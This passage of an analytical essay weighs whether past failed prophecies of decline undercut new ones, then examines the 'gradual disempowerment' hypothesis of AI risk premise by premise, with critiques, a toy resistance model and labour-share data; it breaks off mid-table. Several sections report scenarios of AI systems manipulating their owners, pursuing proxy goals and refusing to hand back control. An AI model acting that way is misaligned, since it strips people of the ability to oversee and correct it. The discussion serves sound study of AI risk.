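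Tainter made one claim that events soon tested, writing in 1988 that no single nation could collapse any longer because a neighbour would absorb it or a stronger power would support it. Three years later the Soviet Union lost central control and split into fifteen countries, and no neighbour absorbed any of them. That looks like a collapse by his own list of signs. In his favour, the new states kept most of the old ministries, schools and police, often with the same officials in charge. They therefore lost much less complexity than Britain did in the fifth century, after the Romans left.

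## What past failures show about a new prediction of decline

Todd's forecast of the Soviet break-up is unusual. Many better-known predictions of decline failed, and sceptics often cite those failures when somebody makes a new one. Written out in full, their argument goes like this:

1. People have always predicted decline.
2. They have nearly always been wrong.
3. The new prediction is of the same kind.
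4. So the new prediction is probably wrong.

In Project Syndicate's *The Decline of the West Revisited*, Shlomo Ben-Ami, a historian and former Israeli foreign minister, notes that thinkers have kept predicting the West's doom since 1918, and concludes that "the debate's recurrence is itself proof that Spengler was wrong". The recurrence is weaker evidence than Ben-Ami claims, because Spengler put the West's final decay after 2200 and so would also have expected Westerners to be arguing about decline a century after his book.

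Others have recently applied the argument to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. A piece in Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old scares over technology, predicts that "history will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong as Ehrlich". The piece also disputes Yudkowsky's account of the technology, so it doesn't rest on Ehrlich's failure alone. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for CSIS, a Washington research institute, James Lewis calls fear of AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says that none of the earlier predicted catastrophes occurred.

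The most careful argument from past failures is Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor. He grants that readers should evaluate each prediction's reasoning separately, but he sees a common pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, some of them vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and activists and film-makers drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest. He concludes only that readers should demand a complete argument before they believe the next prophecy, which is much weaker than saying it is probably false.

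### How often the prophets were wrong

Nobody has counted the predictions of decline, so the share that failed is unknown. It is also doubtful that people have always made some kinds of these predictions. In the Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor finds no widespread fear that technology would destroy civilization until just after the First World War. Jevons's question about coal interested intellectuals but hardly worried the public. Landau-Taylor describes about seven such fears before AI: new weapons between the wars, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

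Seven cases are a small sample. If each threat had an independent 10 percent chance of destroying civilization, there would be a 48 percent chance that none of them did (0.9⁷ is about 0.48). Yet a 10 percent chance would have been a strong reason to worry. Two of the seven cases also remain unresolved, since the climate is still warming and several countries still have nuclear weapons.

The count also depends on how strictly one scores predictions. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would come and European civilization would be "wiped out". Bombers destroyed much of London, Dresden and Tokyo in the war that followed, but civilization survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Baldwin was wrong that civilization would end, but anyone who dismissed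 his warning in 1932 as just another prediction of doom would have been badly prepared for 1940.

Lewis's list in the CSIS essay has a worse scoring problem. It counts one forecast as a false alarm even though the forecast got the event right and came fairly close on its size. In 2019 a pundit warned of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions, and Covid-19 appeared within months. Lewis treats the warning as a failure because the disease killed 7 million people over three years, but that figure includes only officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

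Lewis also concedes that nuclear war posed a real existential threat during the Cold War, though it didn't happen either. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the world would still have had about a 45 percent chance of avoiding it for 80 years. A list of things that didn't happen will therefore include some that were serious dangers.

### Which predictions people remember

People tend to forget warnings that came true, because these soon look like common sense, and so they can overestimate how often warnings fail. In 1925, for example, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the public noticed. Few people now think of him as a prophet of doom. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 warnings come true. If people remember a tenth of the failures, because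 they are funny, but only one in fifty of the successes, they will remember 80 failures and 4 successes. They will believe that 95 percent of warnings fail, when the true figure is 80 percent.

The warnings that become famous may also be worse than average. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists. If other subjects are similar, a sceptic who collects well-known warnings will mostly collect overconfident ones.

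Survivorship bias also affects the record. Rode and Fischbeck point out that people observe apocalyptic forecasts "only in their failure". If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the record will show no successes however high the risk was. This is a strong objection to using past survival as evidence about extinction, but it matters less for ordinary decline. Most people usually survive the fall of a state, though they may lose the schools and libraries that would have preserved the warnings.

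Survivors sometimes preserve the words of the prophets who were right. Jeremiah warned that Babylon would conquer Jerusalem, which it did around 587 BC. His rival Hananiah had promised that Babylon's power would be broken within two years. The exiles and their descendants kept Jeremiah's words as scripture, where Hananiah appears as a false prophet. Because of this selection, a reader who knew only the Bible might conclude that prophets of doom are usually right.

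### Warnings that people heeded

A warning can also fail because people believed it. In a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) called this a "suicidal prophecy", one that changes what people do so much that it doesn't come true. Most authors now call it self-defeating. The paper's title refers to the opposite case, such as a sound bank that collapses because depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent and all withdraw their money. Merton thought both were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit. Popper later called the influence of a prophecy on events the "Oedipus effect", which *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists among several renamings of Merton's idea.

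Anyone whose prediction of decline has failed can say that people heeded the warning. Checking that claim requires finding out whether people acted because of the warning and whether their action removed the cause it named. It also helps to look at places where nobody acted.

The warning about the ozone layer passes this check. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs are too stable to break down near the ground, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, which destroys ozone. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) reports that laboratory measurements, observations of the atmosphere and models have since firmly established the link. In the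 Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase the gases out.

Newman calculated that without the treaty, two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065, according to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*. Nobody can observe a world without the treaty, and the calculation assumes that production of ozone-depleting gases would have kept growing. But the amount of these gases in the air has fallen as expected, and ozone has been recovering since 2000, though full recovery is still decades away. The World Meteorological Organization ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to Wang's (2026) Xinhua report, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*.

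Landau-Taylor mentions the replacement of CFCs while arguing that "the normal operation of industry" could solve the problems people feared. In the same passage, he says that most wealthy countries made firms clean up their pollution. Companies invented the substitutes for CFCs, but governments required the switch because chemists had warned them of the danger. The chemists' forecast was conditional on continued production, so it became void when production stopped and should not be counted as a failure.

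Poison gas is a less certain case. In 1924 Winston Churchill wrote that only the first chapter of a "terrible book" on chemical warfare had been written. Less than a year later, governments signed the Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical weapons. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, Tyler Austin Harper (2024) notes that armies did not use these weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War, and takes this as a sign that action is possible. But the protocol let governments keep their stockpiles, and each side expected the other to retaliate. Italy had ratified the protocol and still used mustard gas in Ethiopia, which could not retaliate with gas. Fear of retaliation probably protected European soldiers more than the warning or the treaty did.

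The excuse that the warning prevented the disaster mostly fails for the year 2000 bug. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted that power grids, banks and air traffic control would fail on 1 January. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. But The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* points out that Russia, China and small African countries spent little and also had few problems.

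The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that countries which made few repairs avoided serious trouble because they depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. This explanation works well for the poorest countries but less well for Italy, which was rich and computerised, did much less than Britain or the United States, and also came through without serious trouble. A better defence of the spending on repairs is that countries which spent little were often using software that American companies had already repaired. The economist John Quiggin concludes in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. The repairs did prevent some failures in business systems, but they can't be credited with preventing a general breakdown, because places that made few repairs didn't have one either.

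Ehrlich's defenders face a similar difficulty over India, whose record harvest of 1968 came too early for his book to have caused it.

### The jeremiad

Some authors predict disaster to reform their audience. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be overthrown in forty days. Its people repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious because his prediction has failed. But if the prediction was meant to make the people of Nineveh change their ways, it succeeded.

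A speech or text of this kind is called a jeremiad, after the prophet Jeremiah. The literary scholar Sacvan Bercovitch gave the best-known account in *The American Jeremiad* (1978). Puritan ministers in seventeenth-century New England preached such sermons on election days and fast days. They reminded the congregation of God's covenant with the founders, listed how the present generation had fallen short, and explained droughts and epidemics as punishment. Then they promised that God would still fulfil his plan for New England if people reformed.

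The historian Perry Miller had read these sermons largely as laments over a failing mission. Bercovitch thought Miller had missed their optimism. The ministers believed God punished New England because he had chosen it, as a father corrects a child, so each disaster was also a sign that the mission would succeed. Bercovitch argued that the sermons made people anxious to keep them working towards the goal. He found the same form in later American politics, where speakers accuse the nation of betraying its founding ideals and call on it to live up to them.

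A minister who preaches this way will find decline in good years and bad, so his sermon is weak evidence of how the year went. New England's ministers kept lamenting its decay while its colonial population nearly tripled between 1660 and 1700. But they were complaining about piety, which can decline even as a population grows. Preaching this way doesn't make a warning false, either. Ministers in the early 1670s warned of God's anger, and in 1675 a war with Native Americans began that was among the deadliest in American history relative to population.

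Horace's advice to rebuild the temples has the same form, and Huntington described something similar when he said that declinists help prevent what they predict. Counting such warnings as failed forecasts is partly a mistake, because their authors wanted them to fail. But a jeremiad usually contains factual claims too. If an author says that crime is rising because people have abandoned religion, readers can check whether crime is rising and whether that is the cause, whatever the author hoped to achieve.

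### What counts as the same kind of prediction

The argument from failed prophets treats all predictions of decline as one group. But Horace predicted worse morals in the next generation, Ehrlich predicted famine, and Todd predicted the Soviet Union's collapse, each from different evidence. Horace's failure is not a reason to doubt Todd's forecast, which drew on infant mortality in Russia.

Every prediction belongs to many groups, and the groups can have very different base rates. One example is a prediction that the United States will break up by 2076.

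| Group | Base rate |
|---|---|
| Huntington's five waves of fear about American decline | None of the five led to a break-up |
| Sovereign states over the past 50 years | About 3 percent disappeared |
| Empires of the last five thousand years, at Ciliberti's average lifespan | About 15 percent end within 50 years |
| Arbesman's 41 ancient empires, with no deadline | All ended |

The second row is a sensible place to start because it most closely resembles the case in period and in what counts as an ending. A sceptic will naturally choose the first row and a pessimist the last, which is the worst choice because it has no time limit to match the prediction's deadline. None of the four groups shares the predicted cause, though. If the prediction is that a disputed election will split the army, the useful comparison is with other countries where an election was disputed and the army was divided,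 even if there are only a few.

Reassuring predictions have also failed. Most specialists on the Soviet Union, for example, expected it to survive. A sceptic who counts failed predictions of decline should count these failures in the same way.

### What constant warnings are worth as evidence

People seem to perceive decline whether or not it occurs. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morals had changed. A majority saw a decline on 84 percent of the questions, and the share of respondents who saw one stayed about the same over the period. But when surveys asked about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before, the answers hardly changed over time. In another study, participants thought morals had been steady before they were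 born and had worsened since. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people perceive decline because they hear mostly bad news about strangers today, while their bad memories of the past fade faster than the good ones.

Mastroianni and Gilbert's evidence that morals have not declined is weaker than their evidence that people believe they have. *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, a critique on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that most of the questions about current behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015. It adds that the share of Americans who trust others fell from about 45 to 30 percent over some fifty years. Mastroianni and Gilbert's method classed this change as negligible because the year explained only 0.8 percent of the variation in answers. The critique is right about this, because individual answers vary so much that even a steady fall from 45 to 30 percent would give almost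 exactly that figure: (0.15² / 12) / (0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.008. People may also be judging each year by the values they grew up with. Still, complaints about morals were about as common in decades when crime fell as in decades when it rose, so they are a poor guide to whether crime is rising or falling.

Bayes' rule gives the value of such complaints as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 15 percent chance that serious decline is coming. If it is coming, the chance that prominent people will be warning about it is 0.95. If it isn't, the chance is 0.90, because somebody nearly always is. After hearing the warnings, the reader should put the probability of decline at

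P(decline | warnings) = (0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85) = 0.1425 / 0.9075 ≈ 0.157

or about 16 percent. The warnings have moved the estimate by less than one percentage point. The table compares this with two other things the reader might learn. All the numbers are invented.

| What the reader learns | Chance of this if decline is coming | Chance if it isn't | 15 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
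| People are warning of decline | 0.95 | 0.90 | 16% |
| Nobody is warning of decline | 0.05 | 0.10 | 8% |
| A measured cause of decline is getting worse | 0.60 | 0.10 | 51% |

An absence of warnings would be more informative than warnings are, but it is rare. A measured cause matters most because it is six times as likely to appear if decline is coming as if it isn't.

Past false alarms show that people warn of decline even when none is coming, which is a reason to assign a high probability to hearing a warning in that case. The higher that probability, the less a new warning can raise the reader's estimate that decline is coming. But with these numbers, a warning can't lower the estimate either. The reader still thinks decline unlikely, at 16 percent, only because the estimate started at 15 percent. A reader with good reason to start at 60 percent would end at 61 percent after the same warnings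 and the same history of false alarms, and would conclude that the prediction was probably right. In Aesop's fable about the boy who cried wolf, the villagers were right that his cries were no longer evidence of a wolf, but wrong to conclude that there was no wolf.

Past failures count against a new prediction by the same person, or one that uses the same method. Someone who has predicted famine three times from population figures alone deserves less trust the fourth time. Past failures can also show which assumptions to check in a new argument, such as the one Cattell and Ehrlich both made, that little else would change.

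Beyond that, readers have to judge a new claim by its mechanism and its data. Many predictions of decline had already failed when Molina and Rowland published their paper in 1974, but those failures had no bearing on whether chlorine destroys ozone, which chemists could test in a laboratory.

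## The argument that AI will gradually disempower humanity, compared with older decline narratives

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) is the fullest statement of the hypothesis that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The paper argues that this could plausibly end in human extinction. Because it describes a mechanism, readers can check the argument one step at a time, regardless of whether earlier predictions of decline came true.

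### The argument in five premises

1. Economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well, partly because they needed people to work, spend, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas.
2. AI will become a cheaper substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. Competition rewards companies and governments that replace people, and those that refuse fall behind.
4. A loss of influence in one system speeds up losses in the others.
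5. Past some point, people no longer have the means to reverse the loss.

The first premise is the least familiar. People control institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think more of their influence comes from institutions needing them to function. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. American workers receive about 60 percent of national output as pay, and consumers buy about 70 percent of it, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. A dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Even harmful ideologies have had limits, because the communities they ruined tended to die out, and the ideologies died with them.

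"Gradual Disempowerment" gives the example of a state that lives on taxes on AI profits. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxing people's work and 20 percent from taxing AI profits (the numbers are invented). A strike that halves people's work for a year would cost the government 40 percent of its revenue. If the shares were 5 and 95 percent, the same strike would cost it 2.5 percent. Citizens could still vote, but the government would have much less to fear from ignoring them. It would also have less reason to educate them, and AI could take over surveillance and policing from officers who might have refused an order.

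Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, much as Nye did with decline. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

Two other authors had described slow losses of control. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected AI systems to pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, until human intentions no longer steered society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes smaller harms, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, that weaken society until one shock causes an irreversible collapse.

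### Objections and replies

States needed peasants for thousands of years and gave them hardly any say, so being needed doesn't guarantee influence. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that being needed still limited how badly rulers treated them, since a ruler who starved the peasants had no harvest to tax. They also cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers made concessions as they came to depend on their subjects for taxes and soldiers. A harder objection to the first premise is that rich democracies support pensioners and disabled people who pay little tax. But those people can vote, and workers who expect to grow old have a reason to support pensions, so this example doesn't show how a state would act if it needed hardly any of its citizens, which nobody has yet observed.

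The closest cases to the disempowerment argument are rentier states, whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue. Norway has a large oil income and is firmly democratic, but it was a democracy before it found oil in 1969, and its government still depends on Norwegian workers. The Gulf monarchies fit the argument better. Their citizens have little political influence, yet the governments pay for their schools and hospitals and give many of them jobs. The comparison therefore supports the prediction that people will lose political influence more than the prediction that their living standards will fall.

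Critics of the second premise point out that machines have always created new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, so people could move to other work, whereas AI that can do nearly all mental work could do the new jobs too. An economist might correctly add that people can always find something to sell, even to a trading partner who is better at everything, but nothing guarantees that they will earn enough to buy food. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce in simplified form, wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If the model is right, good wages in the early years are no evidence against the premise, which makes it harder to test before wages collapse.

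The third premise has drawn the most detailed objections. Tom Davidson, who studies how a small group could use AI to seize power, accepts in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) that people would stop earning wages. But he argues that human owners would still collect the income from their capital, and that competition would give them no reason to hand it over, because they could let an AI run a business unsupervised and keep the profits. If AIs did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading companies and governments would compete until they lost control themselves, because they could ask a truthful AI what the competition would lead to.

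Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small group of people, unless AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its users don't share. He guesses that if researchers solve that problem, everyone losing power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

But owners can lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Christiano imagined investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have an effect on the world. The English case only partly answers Davidson, since the aristocrats lost power to other people. Davidson's objection does seem to weaken the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but Davidson agrees that it offers little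 reassurance to anyone outside the small group.

The obvious objection to the fourth premise is that societies have checks and balances. If companies stop paying wages, the state can tax them and support everyone. Kulveit and colleagues say this only shifts the problem from the economy to the state, because people who live on state payments depend on the state and no longer have economic leverage over it. They add that influence between systems can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money for decades to sway governments and public opinion.

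Kulveit's February 2025 blog post *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* compares the usual conversation to a shell game. People say the state will protect the economy, then that culture will protect the state, and then that the economy or the state will protect culture, although all three would be losing their need for people at once. Davidson has a good answer to part of this. The state could give everyone capital once and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then not depend on a new payment each year, though they would still depend on the state not to change the law.

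The last premise, that the loss becomes irreversible, is the hardest to defend in advance. A slow process gives people time to study it, and Davidson expects them to have powerful AI to help. Kulveit replies that this AI will probably come from a large company or a government rather than from its users, and that weaker AIs will already have changed what those institutions want. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave a simpler argument for irreversibility, that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion artificial employees, nearly everything in the world is done by AIs that don't want to go back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions lose some of their ability to exercise human judgment each time they bypass it, until nobody has the expertise to challenge a decision.

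### Jedlička: where is the resistance?

The most thorough sociological critique is *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026 by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences. It examines Kasirzadeh's paper and that of Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička says both papers describe only positive feedback, in which every change strengthens the next, and do not account for negative feedback, which would slow or reverse the process. He thinks both treat technology as the main actor and society as an onlooker that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

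Jedlička names several things that could change the course of events, the first being how people interpret AI. People respond to what they believe AI is doing, as the depositors in Merton's example respond to a rumour about their bank. If a company dismisses workers after bad business decisions, whether the public blames AI matters more than what caused the layoffs.

Beliefs can then turn into organised action. Jedlička's main example is Marx, whose predictions of class conflict gave political movements an ideology and so helped change the society he described. Jedlička also cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. He thinks today's displaced workers may organise more effectively, because many are highly skilled. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the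 industry, and radicals who have lost their jobs or their independence to it.

Jedlička also doubts that the same disempowerment would happen everywhere, because countries differ. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger social protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over both the technology and what people say about it. Psychological reactions could make disempowerment more or less likely. Children can become attached to robots within days, but people who feel that something is taking away their freedom often try to get it back.

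Jedlička's most original point is that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a break in social life before anyone has built it, which he calls a "social singularity". If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they may restrict or stop it. The prediction of gradual disempowerment would then defeat itself, as the warning about the ozone layer did.

Jedlička's criticism is partly right, but "exclusively" is too strong. Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, includes widespread protests and riots, though they add to the disorder. Her diagram of rising disruption uses a zigzag line to allow for local recoveries, and she asks in a footnote how to recognise when negative feedback can no longer contain the process. Christiano expected "significant populist pushes for reform" and thought some states might put on the brakes. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI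 revenue and cultural norms against handing over too much, though they call such limits mostly stopgaps. All of them expect resistance but assume that it fails. As Jedlička says, they hardly analyse who would organise it or under what conditions it might succeed.

Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging than he suggests. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile machines still spread. The Swing rioters did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom Jedlička cites, thought that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on the use of AI, but they won because the studios needed scripts. According to the first two premises of the disempowerment argument, employers will stop needing people. Resistance should therefore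 work best early on, while strikes can still disrupt employers.

Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that past societies that escaped technological traps may just have been lucky. He gives no probabilities and says the outcomes are indeterminate, which is acceptable in a critique but means that almost any future would fit his own account.

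### Noticing without stopping

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice humanity's gradual disempowerment and coordinate to stop it, and answer, "Not necessarily." Most of their reasons apply even if people do notice. Each step benefits whoever takes it, so a ban means giving up that benefit, and the larger the benefit, the stronger the incentive to evade the ban. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. A country that holds back alone may fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the states whose citizens have lost the most influence. (Tainter objected to *The Limits to Growth* on the same ground.) If protests start, a state with enough AI may predict them and shut them down.

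Christiano adds that there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while. Davidson also tries to make the strongest case for failure. In his version, about twenty leading companies and several blocs of countries compete, people adopt ideologies that justify what they are already doing, and no country lets a foreign AI inspect its own AI closely enough to verify a treaty. He finds the story coherent but doubts that culture would change so much.

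A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let D be the share of their influence that people have lost, from 0 to 1. Competition takes away a further p each year. Resistance depends on alarm, which grows with D, and on the power people still have, which is 1 − D:

dD/dt = p − k × D × (1 − D)

Here k measures how well people turn alarm and power into results. In the table, k is 12 percentage points a year. All the numbers are invented.

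| Influence already lost | Won back by resistance each year | Net loss if competition takes 2 points | Net loss if competition takes 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

If competition takes 2 points a year, the loss stops at about 21 percent, as Jedlička would expect. At 4 points a year it never stops, even though people resist throughout. If prosperity keeps people calm until they have lost 80 percent, they have too little power left to reverse the process even at 2 points a year. So adding negative feedback to the scenarios, as Jedlička wants, doesn't show whether the loss would stop unless we can estimate how strong that feedback is and how soon it starts. Neither he nor Kulveit and colleagues offer such an estimate.

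### Trait by trait

Like many older ideas, the argument changed as it spread to the public. In October 2026, CBS News brought it to a wide audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). The next day, Landymore (2026) retold that report for the technology site Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. The table compares the paper with Landymore's retelling and with older narratives.

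| Trait | In Kulveit and colleagues | In Landymore | Older narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | Yes | Yes | Polybius gave none; Ibn Khaldun did |
| A loss that may go unnoticed | Yes, as a possibility | Yes | Marcuse |
| One cause behind many troubles | Yes | Yes | Spengler, Ibn Khaldun |
| Comfort as a symptom | No | Yes | Marcuse |
| A stated mechanism | Yes, in detail | In outline | Ehrlich had one; Spengler refused to give one |
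| A condition that can fail to hold | Yes | Only "if the trend continues" | *The Limits to Growth* |
| No lost golden age | Yes | Yes | Hesiod and Sallust had one |
| No blame laid on morals | Yes | No | Sallust and Horace blamed morals |
| A cause without close precedent | Yes | Hardly mentioned | Nordau and Henry Adams also thought their age was new |

The most serious weakness in Kulveit and colleagues' paper itself is that it gives no date, so nobody can ever say that disempowerment is overdue. It gives no probability either, although the mechanism it describes doesn't prevent anyone from giving both. The paper quotes Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, who in 2024 saw a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. Critch put four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040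 and 2050. Human survival past 2050 would therefore count against his forecast.

The possibility that people won't notice they are losing power recalls Forster's Machine and Marcuse's contented workers. But Marcuse counted satisfaction as a sign that something was wrong. Kulveit and colleagues say only that growth and apparent prosperity could mask a shift in economic power, and they call a culture produced mostly by AI "not obviously bad in and of itself". They would infer the loss from other evidence, such as who earns the income and who makes the decisions, which might or might not show a loss. Christiano comes closer to Marcuse, because in his account AI systems pursue the appearance of prosperity as one of their goals, so good news would be suspect. Landymore comes closest, with a subtitle about people "being lulled into our slowly unfolding doom".

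Attributing troubles in the economy, culture and government to a single cause is typical of the experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, whose forecasts did worst. Kulveit and colleagues partly avoid this by giving each system its own mechanism, so they could be wrong about culture and still be right about taxation. But all three mechanisms depend on the second premise, that AI will become a cheap substitute for most people, and all three fail if it is false.

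The argument's dependence on AI replacing most workers is also a strength, because it makes the forecast easier to check. If AI stalls well short of that point, the forecast no longer applies, and nobody has to wait centuries to judge it. Landymore asks where things lead "if the trend continues", which is a much vaguer condition.

The mechanism is closest to Ellul's, which also depends on competition. Yet pay and living standards in rich countries rose for decades after he described it in 1954. Ellul had to count this comfort as part of the problem, whereas Kulveit and colleagues can explain the rise more simply, by pointing out that companies still needed workers and customers. That makes their version better than his, but it also means the argument can't be tested against most of the past, when people were still needed.

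Kulveit and colleagues don't describe a past golden age. They say in a footnote that they don't claim present institutions are just or satisfy people completely. They point out that human trafficking is still widespread and that ideologies have driven people to genocide. Their high point is roughly the present, so they can't choose a flattering date in the past, as Sallust did. Their argument is a forecast of decline, since they don't say that it has already gone far.

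"Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't blame anyone's character. In its account, a manager who replaces staff with AI is responding to competitors, and a more virtuous manager would go out of business. Landymore quotes Kulveit on this point but then turns to individual users, mocked as "meat proxies", and to people "so thoughtless" that they let an AI plan a hike and got stranded on a mountain. This repeats Sallust's complaint about soft soldiers. It also suggests the wrong remedy, because in the paper's account better habits among users would change little.

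Kulveit and colleagues call AI the first technology that could replace human thinking in every role it plays in culture, and they make similar claims about work and government. If they are right, the failed forecasts of Horace and Ehrlich are weak evidence against this one, because it names a different cause. But an unprecedented cause also leaves no base rate for judging the forecast, and writers tend to think their own age exceptional. The nearest precedent may be the horse, to which Butler had already compared people in a world of machines. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around the First World War to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and lorries took over their work. People, unlike horses, can own the machines that might replace them and vote against their use.

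## What would count for or against gradual disempowerment

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis clearly answers only the first of the five questions for any prediction of decline. It predicts that people will permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides this outcome into two conditions: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way to regain it. A large and prosperous population could meet both. Kulveit and colleagues give no date or probability, so anyone testing the hypothesis has to supply them.

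The natural baseline is that AI will bring ordinary disruption, as tractors and computers did. On this view, some people will lose their jobs, most of them will find others, and companies and governments will still need people.

To see which view is right, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its part in major corporate decisions, the cultural content it produces, and its use in law and policy. But they don't say how high any of these should go before someone acts, a gap noted in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). The website *Tracking AI Influence* has started to collect such figures. All of them would probably rise even if AI were merely useful, so a rise alone would do little to show which view is right.

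### Pay and jobs

Workers' share of income is the indicator with the longest record. In American businesses outside farming, it peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it fell to 52.8 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). By another measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

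The hypothesis predicts a fall, but most of this one came too early for today's AI to have caused it. The first measure was 63.9 percent in early 2000. It has since fallen 11 points, about seven of them by the early 2010s, a decade before ChatGPT. In a November speech, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr listed three possible causes of the long decline: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and workers' weaker bargaining power. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital also explain part of the decline, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

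Barr also said the decline had been particularly steep over the past year, which looks more like an effect of AI. The economist Gregory Daco disagrees. Interviewed in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributed the recent productivity gains mostly to older automation, cost-cutting and investment. He may well be right, but that is only partly reassuring. If workers have influence because employers need them, they lose some of it when machines replace them, whether or not those machines use AI.

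Employment data show more directly whether AI is replacing people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 American firms, which had 4.6 million workers in the sample when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and compares their yearly job growth from then until April 2026.

| Workers | Least exposed fifth of occupations | Most exposed fifth |
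|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Aged 22–25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

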